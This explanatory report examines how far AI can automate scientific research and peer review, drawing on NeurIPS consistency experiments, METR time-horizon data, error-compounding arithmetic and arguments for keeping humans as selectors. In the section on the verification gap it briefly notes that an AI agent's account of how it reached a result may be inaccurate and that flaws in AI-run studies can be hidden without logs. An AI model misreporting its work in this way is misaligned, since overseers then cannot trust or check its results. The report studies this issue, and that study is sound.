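# How far AI can automate science: producing research, judging it, and the work left to human scientists

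## How research is produced and judged, and what automating it means

Automated science is the use of computer systems to do the work of scientists, including forming hypotheses, running experiments, proving theorems, analysing data, writing papers and assessing the papers of others. Programs have done some of this since the 1960s, one narrow task at a time, but the range is now much wider. Systems built on language models write whole research papers and similar systems review them, so the same technology is used both to produce research and to judge it. How far automation can go depends partly on the task and the field. A computer can check a mathematical proof in minutes, while testing a claim about a drug requires patients and takes years.

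### The stages of a study

A study starts with a question. Suppose a biologist wants to know which yeast gene carries the instructions for a particular enzyme. The biologist forms a hypothesis that it is one gene and not its neighbour, works out what would follow if that were true, and designs an experiment for which the rival hypotheses predict different results. In mathematics, a proof takes the place of the experiment. Next, the researcher analyses the measurements to see what they show and whether chance could explain them, then writes a manuscript. A journal or conference sends it out for peer review, in which other researchers in the field assess the manuscript before the journal or conference decides whether to publish it. The last stage is uptake, when other people build on the work, try to repeat it, or ignore it. Real projects seldom run in this order, because a failed experiment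 sends researchers back to the hypothesis and reviewers often ask for more analysis.

A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, which enables it to answer questions and write prose and code. An agent is a system in which a language model works towards a goal over many steps, using tools such as web search, a code interpreter or laboratory equipment and adjusting its plan to the results.

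Automating one stage of research means giving a machine a task that people have already defined. The best-known case is AlphaFold 2, which predicts a protein's shape from its sequence. People chose the problem, the training data and the measure of success, and they decide what to do with each prediction. End-to-end automation would cover every stage, from choosing the question to checking the result. AI research systems fall between the two. They carry out several stages themselves, such as forming an idea, running the experiments and writing the paper.

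King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, grades AI systems used in science from 0 to 5 by how much people intervene. At level 0 the machine is an ordinary calculating tool, and at level 1 it performs one bounded task. A level 2 system links several tasks, but people still choose among its proposals and carry information from step to step. At level 3 the system selects and runs experiments on its own, but people fix the question and the permitted actions beforehand. At level 4 people set only the broad domain, the resources and the ethical limits. At level 5 the system finds the important problems itself and invents new concepts and methods. The scale measures only autonomy, so a level 3 system could make an important discovery and a level 5 system could produce trivial or wrong work. In King's assessment, no existing system has the breadth and open-ended autonomy of a first-rate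 human scientist, and current systems rarely decide for themselves which problems matter. Scientists often call this ability research taste, meaning judgement about which questions are worth asking and which results matter.

Joining the stages is harder than automating them separately, because a person working between two stages also catches mistakes, such as a well-written hypothesis that makes no scientific sense or a correct statistical analysis that answers the wrong question. If each of the seven stages is done correctly 90% of the time, errors are independent, and nobody catches them, fewer than half of all studies will be sound (0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48). So a system that does each stage well on its own may still need someone or something to check the whole study.

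### From DENDRAL to language models

The founding project was DENDRAL, which a team at Stanford built in the 1960s and 1970s to infer the structure of molecules from mass spectrometry, a technique that breaks molecules up and measures the masses of the pieces. DENDRAL combined chemists' knowledge, written as explicit rules, with a search through possible structures, and it reached expert level in that one speciality. A companion program, Meta-DENDRAL, learned such rules from examples. BACON, which Patrick Langley, Herbert Simon and two colleagues described in full in 1987, multiplied, divided and subtracted columns of numbers to find results that stayed constant. Under Kepler's third law, for example, the cube of a planet's distance from the sun divided by the square of its orbital period is the same for every planet. BACON could rediscover forms of well-known laws this way. DENDRAL and BACON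 both worked mainly on data that people had already collected and arranged, and that preparation is a large part of the labour of discovery.

The robot scientist Adam, which its builders described in papers from 2004 and 2009, collected its own data. It held background knowledge about yeast genes and a set of competing hypotheses in logical form, chose experiments that would distinguish between them, ran the experiments with laboratory robots, and used the results to update the probability of each hypothesis. King, who led the project, calls Adam the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge through such cycles, though it could work only in one small, highly structured area of biology. Language models removed much of that restriction for work that needs only a computer. The AI Scientist, a 2024 system, goes from an idea in machine learning to a finished manuscript. In 2023 researchers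 began giving whole manuscripts to models such as GPT-4 and comparing the comments with those of human referees. These were the first AI reviewers as this report uses the term, meaning systems built on a language model that read a manuscript and write a review, with or without a score. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes how live conferences then adopted AI, first to help with an author checklist in 2024, then to give human reviewers feedback in 2025, and then in the AAAI-26 pilot, which gave every paper under full review an official AI review.

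### What peer review is for

Most people outside universities know peer review as what makes published science trustworthy. Verma (2026) points out in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* that reviewers are mostly unpaid, and that many are graduate students, postdoctoral researchers and junior professors. Their reports serve at least five purposes, and much of the disagreement about AI reviewers arises because people have different purposes in mind.

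One of a reviewer's tasks is to find errors, such as a gap in a proof, a missing control, or a conclusion that the statistics do not support. Reviewers vary a good deal in how carefully they check. On the 2021 review form of NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, a reviewer could choose "fairly confident" to describe their assessment while acknowledging that they had not carefully checked the mathematics.

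Judging a paper's significance is different from checking its correctness, because a paper can be entirely correct and interest no one. That judgment takes research taste, and it has no answer key. Reviewers also improve papers by asking for clearer explanations or further experiments, which helps even when the paper is rejected.

Selective venues also have to allocate scarce places. When NeurIPS (2026) chose 102 workshops from 454 valid proposals, the acceptance rate was 21.5% for Sydney and 25.4% for Paris. The organisers attributed the difference to the number of proposals and rooms at each site, so a workshop rejected in Sydney may have had nothing wrong with it. Yet journalists, doctors and hiring committees who cannot assess a paper themselves treat its acceptance by a selective venue as a judgement of its quality, even though the decision also depended on space.

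Conferences commonly combine reviewers' judgments of correctness and significance into one number. The NeurIPS scale of 2021 ran from 1, "trivial or wrong", to 10, a seminal paper in the top 5% of those accepted. A 1 could therefore mean either that a theorem was false or that it was true but dull, while a 10 ranked the paper against its competitors. Some journals separate the two judgments. PLOS One asks reviewers to judge technical correctness but not perceived importance. In July 2026, Transactions on Machine Learning Research (TMLR) began a trial in which each submission gets one AI review, restricted to soundness, alongside the usual human reviews. A journal could therefore let a machine take over error-finding before anyone has settled whether it can judge significance.

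### How consistent human reviewers are

To judge whether AI reviewers match human ones, we need to know how much human reviewers agree with each other. The best evidence comes from two experiments at NeurIPS. In 2014 the program chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, sent about a tenth of the submissions to two independent committees, and they reported the results in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). The 2021 chairs repeated the experiment on a larger scale, and neither committee for a paper knew that a second copy existed. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports the results.

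| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with two independent committees | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one committee accepted | 43 | 203 |
| Neither accepted (in 2021 this includes 118 papers that authors withdrew) | 101 | 580 |
| Share of one committee's acceptances that the other rejected | 49% | 51% |

The last row shows the best-known result. In 2021 the two committees issued 206 and 195 acceptances, 401 in total, and in 203 of those cases (50.6%) the other committee rejected the paper. If the conference had run its review again with different people, about half the programme would have changed.

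The second committee rejected 50.6% of the papers that the first had accepted. If it had instead chosen papers by lottery at the same 22.7% acceptance rate, it would have rejected 77.3% of them. Perfect agreement would put the figure at zero, so the real committees removed about a third of the disagreement that a lottery would produce ((77.3 − 50.6)/77.3 ≈ 0.35). The committees disagreed on only 23.0% of all papers, but that figure makes the process look more consistent than it is, because at such a low acceptance rate most papers would be rejected twice by chance alone. Even two lotteries would disagree on only 35.1% of all papers (2 × 0.227 × 0.773).

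Where does the noise come from? Cortes and Lawrence fitted a simple model to around 6,000 scores from 2014. It splits the score that reviewer *j* gives to paper *i* into three parts:

score(*i*, *j*) = *f*(*i*) + *b*(*j*) + *e*(*i*, *j*)

Here *f* is the quality that all reviewers see in the paper, *b* is the general harshness or generosity of the reviewer, and *e* is that reviewer's private opinion of that paper. The estimated variances were 1.28 for *f*, 0.24 for *b* and 1.27 for *e*. Once one corrects for harshness, the shared part makes up 1.28/(1.28 + 1.27), almost exactly half. The other half is opinion that the next reviewer does not share. (The shared half is not necessarily truth, either. If all reviewers in a field have the same prejudice, the model counts it as quality.)

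The 2021 chairs also asked senior committee members about the papers on which the committees had split, and received responses on 99 of them. Of these, 48% described a borderline paper with no real disagreement behind the split, 45% stood by their own committee's decision, and 7% conceded that the other committee had been right. In some cases one committee had found an incorrect proof, a methodological flaw or close earlier work that the other had missed. Four papers that one committee had accepted were eventually rejected for what the chairs considered a fatal flaw. A better checker, human or machine, could remove the noise that comes from such missed errors. It is much less clear that anything could or should remove differences in enthusiasm. Even co-authors disagreed with one another about a third of the time when they ranked their joint NeurIPS submissions.

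The two committees disagreed most about which papers deserved special recognition. One picked 29 papers for oral or spotlight presentation and the other picked 25, but only three papers were on both lists. By the same measure, these selections were only 8% better than chance. Cortes and Lawrence followed the 2014 papers for seven years and found that review scores correlated with later citations among rejected papers, but had almost no correlation among accepted ones (0.05, with a standard error of the same size). Citations are a crude measure of influence, and accepted papers span a narrower band of scores, which weakens any correlation. Still, the result is consistent with reviewers being able to recognise weak papers but not rank good ones.

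The experiments cover only one conference in one field, and some authors in 2021 answered only the more favourable of their two sets of reviews, which may have skewed the results somewhat. Cortes and Lawrence themselves raise a more important caution, that consistent reviews are not necessarily correct. Two committees that selected papers by the length of the reference list would agree perfectly. An AI reviewer could likewise give a paper the same wrong verdict every time, so a high rate of agreement cannot by itself show that it reviews well.

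### More papers than reviewers

Interest in AI reviewers is due in large part to the growth in submissions. AAAI, the conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, received about 15,000 submissions for 2025. For 2026 it received more than 30,000 abstracts, followed by nearly 29,000 full papers from over 75,000 authors, and it expanded its committee to more than 28,000 people, almost three times the previous year's size. NeurIPS had 1,678 submissions at the time of the first experiment, and its total grew from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025, according to the conference's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). Submissions to ICLR, another large machine-learning conference, rose from 11,603 to 19,525 in a single year, and its acceptance rate fell from 32% to 27% (ICLR, 2026). Hiemstra (2026) gives a figure of 60,000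 submissions for the 2027 meeting, but the source is a personal social-media post, which is weak evidence for a number that large.

The number of reviewers does not grow as fast as the number of submissions. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) reports that ICML, another machine learning conference, had over 24,000 papers and 17,000 reviewers in 2026. At three reviews a paper, that is more than four reviews for every reviewer. More submissions do not necessarily make decisions worse. Beygelzimer and colleagues found no sign that NeurIPS decisions had become noisier between 2014 and 2021, while submissions rose more than fivefold. But that growth came before language models could write a passable paper, and nobody has published a comparable experiment on the increase since then.

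Some venues now limit how many papers each author can submit. The preprint server arXiv, where researchers post papers without peer review, has capped individual submissions (Jones, 2026, *How can research platforms deal with the 'slop' deluge?*). *Publishing a paper a week is a bad thing, actually* (Cutts, 2026) gives the limit as two a month. TMLR introduced annual quotas per author in June 2026. AAAI is also using AI in the first phase of review for its 2027 conference, where each main-track paper gets two human reviews and one AI-generated review that does not count towards the decision.

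## The view that machines will do all of research

On the most ambitious view of automated science, machines will in time carry out every stage of a study, reviewing included, as well as the best human scientists do. The argument runs as follows:

1. Machines have already done each stage of research in some field.
2. The tasks they can complete keep getting longer, and they complete them more reliably.
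3. No stage needs anything that a machine must lack.
4. Machines will therefore come to do whole studies, in every field, without people.

Different AI systems have carried out single stages of research in different fields. Adam chose and ran its own experiments, The AI Scientist writes up ideas it generated itself, AI systems proved long-open theorems in 2026, and AAAI had a language model review every paper under full review. The AI Scientist goes through the whole sequence, including a review of its own manuscript, but it works only in machine learning, where experiments run on a computer.

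### Who holds the view

Hiroaki Kitano, a systems biologist, has argued for such machines for a decade. Kitano (2016), in *Artificial intelligence to win the Nobel Prize and beyond*, blamed human cognitive limits for leaving scientific discovery "at the level of a cottage industry". Kitano (2021), in *Nobel Turing Challenge*, set the goal of building AI scientists that do research autonomously, make major discoveries and "win a Nobel Prize by 2050". Such a system would have to make discoveries at scale with little human help, choose its research topics strategically and explain in publications why the results matter. The prize is a symbol, and Kitano would consider the challenge practically met once the Nobel committee had to worry about whether a candidate was a person.

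Kitano does not expect human scientists to disappear. He denies that the goal implies AI will make all major discoveries. In *When robots become researchers*, an article from the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology, he says that "the robots aren't going to take over". His work supports the claim that a machine could do everything a top scientist does, which is weaker than the claim that machines will do all of science.

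Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026), who work mainly at the Tokyo company Sakana AI and at universities in Britain and Canada, built The AI Scientist to automate the whole research process. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* describes the system as the first to achieve "full end-to-end automation" of science and announces an era in which "the process of discovery is no longer a solely human pursuit". One of the three manuscripts they submitted to a conference workshop scored high enough for acceptance. They expect further progress because the system's papers improve as the underlying models improve, and because the tasks that AI can complete keep getting longer. They think many of today's problems with writing and debugging code may soon go away.

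In October 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, called it plausible that the company would have "an intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it has built an 'automated research intern'*. In *Research acceleration*, published on 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that by its own measurements it had reached the intern goal. The intern is a system that can "carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled person several days. The automated AI researcher is meant to "work under human supervision to further progress on deep learning and alignment", alignment being the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend.

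The definition of the intern gives a rough task length, but the definition of the researcher gives neither a task length nor a success rate, so it may be hard to tell in March 2028 whether the company has succeeded. Both definitions keep a person in charge, and people at OpenAI still set the research priorities. A system could meet either definition and still be well below level 5 on King's scale, where the machine finds the important problems itself.

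### How long and how reliably machines can work

The evidence on task length comes mostly from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) defined a model's 50% time horizon as how long people with the right expertise typically take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The horizon was about 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model in early 2025, and for the best models it had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Growth then sped up, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, describes a jump from about five hours to about 12 between two Claude models released two and a half months apart. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites figures from The Information that by November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take people about a working week, and that the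 doubling time had fallen to 3.6 months. In January of that year, Cotra's median guess for the time horizon at the end of the year had been 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40.

These numbers are imprecise. METR (2026) put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from under two hours to over 20. It also warns that the horizon measures how much human labour a model can replace, not how long the model can work alone. The trend is more reliable than any single figure. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A systematic error in those times, however, could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Extrapolating the trend is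 also a problem because equal multiples of task length are not equally hard to achieve. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, calculated that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

A 50% success rate is also poor for work that other people will build on. GPT-5, a 2025 model, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success but only 25 minutes at 80%, according to METR figures quoted in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). The 80% horizon is growing too, though. By May 2026 it had reached 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, according to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026). This is about seven times GPT-5's figure, in under a year.

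### Whether any stage needs something machines lack

Kitano's case that no stage does starts from Herbert Simon's view that science is problem-solving, and that scientists solve problems largely by search. Shinya Yamanaka wanted to reprogram ordinary cells into stem cells. He searched for candidate factors with bioinformatics, then used experiments to narrow them down to four. Even accidents fit the scheme, in Kitano's reading. Plastics that conduct electricity go back to an intern in Hideki Shirakawa's laboratory who used far too much of a chemical and got a thin film. Kitano treats the mistake as a random step outside the usual search range, followed by ordinary optimisation. (It is harder to describe as search the moment at which Shirakawa saw that the film was worth pursuing.)

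Kitano proposes machines that generate and test as many hypotheses as possible, instead of using research taste to pick the ones that look important. A dull result is sometimes needed to reach a major one, so a scientist who follows only promising leads may miss the major result. Many scientists would object that asking the right question matters more than searching hard, and Kitano responds with the history of chess. Early AI researchers widely believed that brute force would never master complex problems like chess and that programs would need rules of thumb, but massive computing and machine learning eventually succeeded.

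Kitano acknowledges that science differs from chess because the possible hypotheses are unlimited, published knowledge is vague and often wrong, and testing an idea can take an expensive experiment. He thinks automation can make these problems manageable, starting with a narrow kind of hypothesis, such as which molecules interact in a cell. But he grants that no machine has unlimited resources, so it will have to sample the possible hypotheses. Choosing the sample means deciding which hypotheses are worth testing, and that requires something very like the scientific taste that exhaustive search was supposed to replace.

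Current models do worst at this kind of judgement. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. In one of the new tests, models designed evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A likely reason is the way developers train them. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding, works well in mathematics and coding because a computer can check the answer. It is much harder to apply to choosing a research direction, where success is ill-defined and may take years to show.

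None of this proves that machines must lack judgement, and predictions of permanent limits on AI have often been wrong. But the trend in time horizons comes mostly from tasks with checkable answers, so it is weak evidence of when the gap will close. Yamada and colleagues are themselves unsure how far AI can produce ideas that resemble the great conceptual leaps in science.

### From each stage to the whole study

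Suppose machines could do every stage. It would still not follow that they could do a whole study, because errors accumulate, as in the earlier example of seven stages at 90%. The table gives the chance that every step of a longer study succeeds, again if errors are independent and nobody catches them:

| Reliability of each step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 8% | 0.6% |
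| 99% | 90% | 61% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 90% |

If each step of a ten-step project has a 95% chance of succeeding, all ten succeed only about 60% of the time. If each has a 99% chance, all ten succeed about 90% of the time. A small improvement per step therefore makes the whole project much more likely to succeed, which supports the optimists' view. But a project of a hundred steps needs each one to be almost perfect.

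The same reasoning applies to time horizons. If a system has a constant chance of making a fatal mistake in each hour of human work, and its 50% horizon is a 40-hour week, it will reach 80% reliability only on tasks of up to about 13 hours, and 99% only on those of up to about 35 minutes. The assumption is crude and, if anything, overestimates the horizon at high reliability. For GPT-5 it predicts an 80% horizon of 44 minutes, but the measured figure was 25 minutes.

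Defenders of full automation reply that agents check their steps and repair errors rather than simply carrying them forward. In the earlier example, each of ten steps succeeds 95% of the time. If a check catches four in five failures, never rejects good work and allows one fresh attempt with the same odds, each step succeeds 98.8% of the time and all ten succeed 89% of the time. If the check catches only one failure in five, all ten succeed 66% of the time. The reply is therefore sound where mistakes are easy to detect.

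The AI Scientist has several such loops. When an experiment crashes, the earlier version of the system passes the error message to a coding agent, which gets up to four attempts to fix the program. The later version marks failed experiments as buggy and returns to some of them, and an image-reading model checks the plots for faults. Code that runs smoothly but tests the wrong idea is harder to spot than a crash or a missing label, and Yamada and colleagues list incorrect implementations of the main idea among the common failures. Language models also criticise the code and choose which experiments to continue, but a checking model that misunderstands the idea in the same way as the model that wrote the code will approve the mistake, and then the errors are no longer independent.

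People also did some of the checking. The team selected the most promising outputs at each stage, partly by checking whether the code correctly implemented the idea. Yamada and colleagues point out that without this filtering the system would have produced the same papers, along with others, at a higher total cost, but somebody would still have had to find the good ones.

A better answer to the arithmetic is that time horizons are measured on whole tasks, so they already include any repairs the agent makes. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reports that agents seemed to struggle more with stringing actions together than with single steps. If so, the rise from 50 minutes to a working week is direct evidence that machines are getting better at joining steps. That evidence covers only the kinds of tasks tested, and a week of well-specified software work is still a long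 way from a research programme that lasts years and changes direction.

If only part of research is automated, the remaining human work also limits how much it can speed up. OpenAI says that progress in AI needs all the steps to "go right together", and it expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of its researchers' effort. If people still do a tenth of the work at the old pace, for example, a project can become at most ten times faster, however quick the machines are. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) argue in *Science at the Frontier* that, in science generally, gains in some tasks may do little for overall progress if other essential tasks remain bottlenecks.

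### Forecasts

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, polled its own staff and the American public. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of the staff who responded, and 39% of US adults, expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. A Korean summary of the study, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), dates the polls to August 2026 and gives the samples as 1,334 employees and 10,980 adults. The two groups had similar views of what AI could already do. Employees see the technology up close, but they also chose to work at an AI company, and many have money at stake. AI could make one such discovery without being able to run a whole field, so even the employees' answers are not a forecast that human research will end.

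Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about a harder milestone. Its panel includes AI experts and superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events. They considered a commercial AI system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming this happens, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, and the experts put a 25% chance on a date before 2039. Since these dates are conditional, the experts' answers imply only about a 40% chance by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5).

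That milestone fits science poorly because it covers every office occupation, from law to accounting, but leaves out physical work. AI could automate much of research before reaching it, or reach it while people still ran the experiments in most laboratories. The panel may also be too cautious. Its median forecasts for the longest 80% horizon by the end of 2026 were 3.4 hours from experts and 3.5 from superforecasters, and Mythos came within half an hour of both before the survey closed.

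## The view that machines should produce and people should select

Some researchers think full automation is the wrong goal even if machines become capable of it. In *The Mirage of Autonomous AI Scientists*, the computer scientist Chenhao Tan (2025) instead proposes that AI generate ideas, hypotheses, experimental plans and code, while people decide which of them matter, evaluate them and take responsibility for their choices. Tan and Haokun Liu have also built a platform for working this way.

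Tan starts from the claim that discoveries have no value apart from human needs and priorities. People decide which problems are important, and they have limited time, attention and money. Funders therefore choose among proposals, and scientists choose which hypotheses to test and which papers to read. For this reason, Tan sees science as a problem of allocating resources, and thinks AI companies are mistaken to treat it as a problem of intelligence. If AI wrote millions of papers, scientists might never notice the few that contained breakthroughs. Testing more hypotheses would also require paying for more experiments.

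On this view, scientists act mainly as selectors, who decide where resources go, and as evaluators, who gather the information needed to decide well. Selection continues throughout a project, as scientists judge from incoming results which directions to abandon. Evaluation includes spotting flaws in an experiment that AI designed and catching errors in its code before they spread. Tan compares automating all of this to having a forklift lift your weights at the gym, which defeats the purpose, though the forklift could usefully bring you more weights.

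### Why good results become hard to find

The essay *Mass-produced science is coming. What happens to scientists?*, on the neuroscience news site The Transmitter, compares AI research to factory-made cloth. AI will make both good and bad research easy to produce, so telling them apart will become a key challenge. A neuroscientist who wants to know whether neurons in some brain area respond to visual stimuli may soon find it easier to have an agent compute the answer from open data than to search the literature. But if thousands of agents analyse the same dataset, some will find striking patterns by chance.

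Suppose AI produces 10,000 hypotheses, of which 1% are true, and a checker has 95% sensitivity (it passes 95% of the true ones) and 95% specificity (it rejects 95% of the false ones). The checker passes 95 of the 100 true hypotheses but also 495 of the 9,900 false ones, so only 16% of the hypotheses that pass are true (95/590). The table compares this checker with others.

| Sensitivity | Specificity | True hypotheses passed | False hypotheses passed | Share of passes that are true |
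|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 95 | 495 | 16% |
| 100% | 95% | 100 | 495 | 17% |
| 95% | 99% | 95 | 99 | 49% |
| 95% | 99.9% | 95 | 10 | 91% |

Rejecting more of the false hypotheses helps a great deal, while catching every true one barely helps. The result also depends on what share of the hypotheses are true. If only one in a thousand were, 98% of what the first checker passed would be false. A machine that produces more ideas by adding weaker ones therefore makes selection harder.

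Errors waste scarce laboratory time when only a few hypotheses can be tested. DeBardeleben (2026), in *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce*, imagines a search for a material that can survive extreme conditions. AI agents propose 10,000 compositions and use simulations to cut them to 40. The programme chooses six to make, but only two fit the instrument schedule. If a laboratory with two slots filled them at random from the hypotheses that the first checker in the table passed, both would be false about 70% of the time, compared with less than 1% of the time for the last checker.

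A second check helps if its errors are independent of the first check's errors. Another checker with 95% accuracy would cut the 590 hypotheses to about 90 true and 25 false, so 78% would be true. But if it made exactly the same mistakes as the first, the share would stay at 16%. DeBardeleben, of Los Alamos National Laboratory, warns that several models can make the same error because they share training data and assumptions.

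### Producing faster than checking

Mo (2026) calls the distance between scientific output and our ability to check it the "verification gap" in *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm*, an ICML position paper that reports no new experiment. The gap is older than AI agents. In a 2015 project, only 36% of the psychology studies retested replicated with statistically significant results.

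Mo estimates how much the gap could widen by extending METR's trend, in which task length doubles every four to seven months. Over five years that means roughly 8 to 15 doublings, or a factor of about 250 to 30,000, if people's capacity to check stays constant. The estimate is better as an illustration than as a forecast, because task length does not measure output. An agent that moves from hour-long tasks to month-long ones may still deliver one result at a time. The calculation also leaves out any help that machines give with checking. A widening gap is still plausible, because agents can explore thousands of options in parallel and people cannot.

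Mo's argument about trust does not depend on these numbers. Human scientists cannot fully explain their reasoning either, but colleagues can question them, and they can lose their reputations or their jobs. An AI agent has no career to lose, and its account of how it reached a result may not be accurate. Mo wants automatic records of agents' actions to replace these social checks. The finished paper is often not enough to judge the work. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, found flaws in AI-run studies that reviewers could easily miss without the logs and code.

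Mo argues against leaving the checking to AI as well. If we cannot trust AI-generated research without checking it, Mo reasons, we cannot trust AI-generated checks either, so each check needs another until a human makes a judgement. This is too strong for mathematics, where a proof checker can end the regress. The argument is more convincing for questions that no proof or experiment can settle, such as whether a result matters.

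### Whether people choose better than machines

Tan's division of labour will last only if people remain better than machines at selecting and evaluating, or if there is some other reason to leave these tasks to them. The Transmitter expects people to steer research only until AI knows better than they do which questions they want answered, and to validate results only until readers trust AI more than other people to separate truth from hype. Similarly, hand-loom weavers prospered on cheap yarn and high demand after machines took over spinning in the 1760s, but power looms replaced them in the early 1800s.

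In at least one kind of selection, AI may already be better than people. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, gave experts pairs of research ideas and asked which would score better on a set of benchmarks. Majority votes among five experts were right on 48.9% of 45 pairs, no better than chance. A version of GPT-4.1 that the team had trained on 6,000 earlier pairs, and that could also search the literature, was right on 64.4%. The difference is only seven pairs, but the system was also right on 77% of the full test set of 1,585 pairs. Models without this training did no better than chance.

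The test covers choosing the method that will score higher on a benchmark, but Tan's idea of selection also includes deciding whether the benchmark is worth improving. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) tries to get closer to this second skill by training a model on signals such as citations to judge which of two papers is better. Such a model learns to prefer what scientists have rewarded, including work they rewarded because it was fashionable.

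Machines have done worse when they had to choose their own research ideas. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) had AI agents search the literature up to the end of 2025 and write more than 90,000 research proposals, then compared these with papers that people published in the same areas in 2026. The proposals matched the ideas in those papers only 18% as well as the papers matched one another. Experts who did not know where the ideas came from gave the lowest ratings to proposals that matched no human paper, which suggests that these were not opportunities people had missed. Several of the six models were small and cheap, so stronger models might do better.

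The same experiment casts doubt on Tan's claim that AI widens the range of ideas. Zhong and colleagues scored diversity by how much each proposal differed from its closest neighbours. In the field of machine learning systems, human papers scored 85%. Proposals from Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite scored 17% when the agents chose their own topics, and 53% when they were assigned topics and could see earlier proposals. So most of the ideas AI adds may resemble one another, unless people or software push it in different directions.

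Human judgement is not a fixed standard either. Each NeurIPS committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted, and *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) reports that scientists' ratings of research ideas change over time. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes a case in which Gary Peltz of Stanford chose two existing drugs to test against liver scarring, and the company's Co-Scientist system chose three. In tests on human liver cells, two of the system's drugs helped and neither of Peltz's did. Five drugs are a tiny sample, and the company picked the example, but it shows that an experienced scientist can select worse than a machine.

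### Whether people have time to choose

People could remain the better judges and still not have time to judge everything machines produce. DeBardeleben cites the 722 mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026, produced by a model that was given about 4,000 open problems. A mathematician who took a week to understand each manuscript would need about 14 years to read them all. Many of the proofs have computer-checkable versions, which makes it much easier to check that they are correct, but someone still has to decide which results deserve attention.

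Tan expects that handing production to AI will let scientists put more effort into selection. Duede, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *The unintended consequences of large language models as a labor-augmenting technology*, use a mathematical model to show why the extra time may go elsewhere. In the model, a researcher first spends time finding out a project's value, *v*, and then either abandons it or develops it for a time *t*. The payoff is *v* × *u*(*t*), where *u*(*t*) is the share of the project's value that the researcher has obtained after that much work, with diminishing returns. The researcher does best by stopping when

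*v* × *u*′(*t*) = λ

The left side is what a little more work on this project would add, and λ is what the researcher could gain on average by spending that time on research in general. If AI makes it quicker to find promising projects, λ rises and researchers become choosier, but they also stop work on each chosen project sooner. If AI speeds up the tasks required for publication, researchers publish weaker projects and also develop each one less thoroughly. They become more thorough only when AI speeds up optional work, such as follow-up experiments.

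The model generously assumes that AI saves time at negligible cost and without adding errors. But it also holds the incentives of science fixed, whereas Tan wants to change them by giving scientists credit for identifying promising ideas early and for evaluating research well. If careful evaluation were better rewarded, researchers would have a reason to spend the saved time on it.

### Accountability and better tools

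DeBardeleben considers the objection that capable machines will make selection easy too, and replies that reasoning cannot supply a measurement nobody has made or the authority to commit an institution's resources. Tan argues that even if AI becomes good at choosing, it cannot be accountable for its choices. King notes that an AI system cannot currently lose a professional licence, accept legal liability or compensate anyone it harms.

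In *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, Heidari and Mohseni (2026) assume that AI is better at the core tasks of science and argue that people should still direct research. They compare setting research priorities to holding an election. Even if AI could predict the winner with certainty, announcing the prediction could not replace the vote, because the result gets its authority from citizens deliberating and voting. They propose that a named researcher be accountable for each question a project pursues, give reasons for pursuing it, and have real power to reject AI's proposals.

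This is a good reason to leave the choice of goals to people, but it does not show that people should do all the selecting. A patients' group can decide that a disease deserves research and let a machine choose the compounds to test. Being accountable also does not make a person better at checking. King warns that if a person merely signs off on a machine's work, someone may seem accountable although nobody has really reviewed it. DeBardeleben cites work by Margaret Mitchell and colleagues on how a fast stream of agent actions can reduce review to routine approval.

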